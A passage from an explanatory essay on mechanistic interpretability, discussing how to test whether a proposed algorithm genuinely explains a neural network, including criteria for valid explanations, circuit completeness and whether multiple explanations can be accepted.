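Even when a map succeeds on new inputs, it might be powerful enough to have learned the general rule itself, in which case it could also succeed on an untrained network. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy. If that map does equally well on the same new inputs, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. If only the trained network passes, the test rules out the most obvious kind of spurious match, but two different algorithms may still both fit the network on the new inputs.

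### What counts as a valid explanation

Another response is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings.

1. It is about the network itself, not a larger system of prompts and tools around it.
2. It refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to convenient fictions.
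3. It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
4. Evidence could show it to be false.

The last condition matters because, if Sutter and colleagues' assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that some map makes the crossed algorithm fit, so no result could refute that claim. Similarly, in Newman's example, some relation among four units was bound to have the right pattern. But the next swap could refute the claim that one particular map fits. This suggests that investigators should fix the map, or at least a narrow class of maps, before they see the results that they will use to test it.

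The other conditions don't single out one of the surviving explanations. Both halves of the redundant XOR network are real, and each gives a complete chain of causes. For cases like this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a stricter standard, "explanatory faithfulness", which requires the explanation's steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. They also argue that each network has one ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, and that good explanations approach it.

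But an algorithm has steps like "x₁ matches x₂", while a network's activations are numbers. We need a rule to decide whether the two correspond, and choosing that rule was the original problem. So this standard rules out explanations that only predict the output, but when several alignment maps are available, we can't apply it unless we already know which one to use.

Méloux and colleagues recommend requiring investigators to also account for the parts of the network they leave out. A circuit that works with everything else deleted may fail when some of the rest returns, as the small pronoun circuits in the four-layer language model did. This requirement could eliminate many of their 85 circuits. It probably shouldn't eliminate either half of the redundant XOR network, and it wouldn't, because each half still works when the other is present.

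### Accepting more than one explanation

The remaining option is to keep every explanation that serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrange's way or Hamilton's. The two formulations are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

This is reasonable when the explanations agree about everything we might do to the network, but less so when they agree only about what we have done so far. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows the difference. It compares two pairs of inputs. One part records whether x₁ matches x₂, and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part records whether x₃ matches x₄, but we can calculate this from the two existing parts, so the circuit implements the neighbours algorithm by the minimal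 standard.

The neighbours algorithm is as good as a description of the circuit's actual parts for predicting its answers. But to make the circuit ignore x₃ and x₄, an engineer would have to change the rule that produces the final answer. She couldn't switch off the second comparison, as the algorithm suggests, because the circuit has no such comparison.
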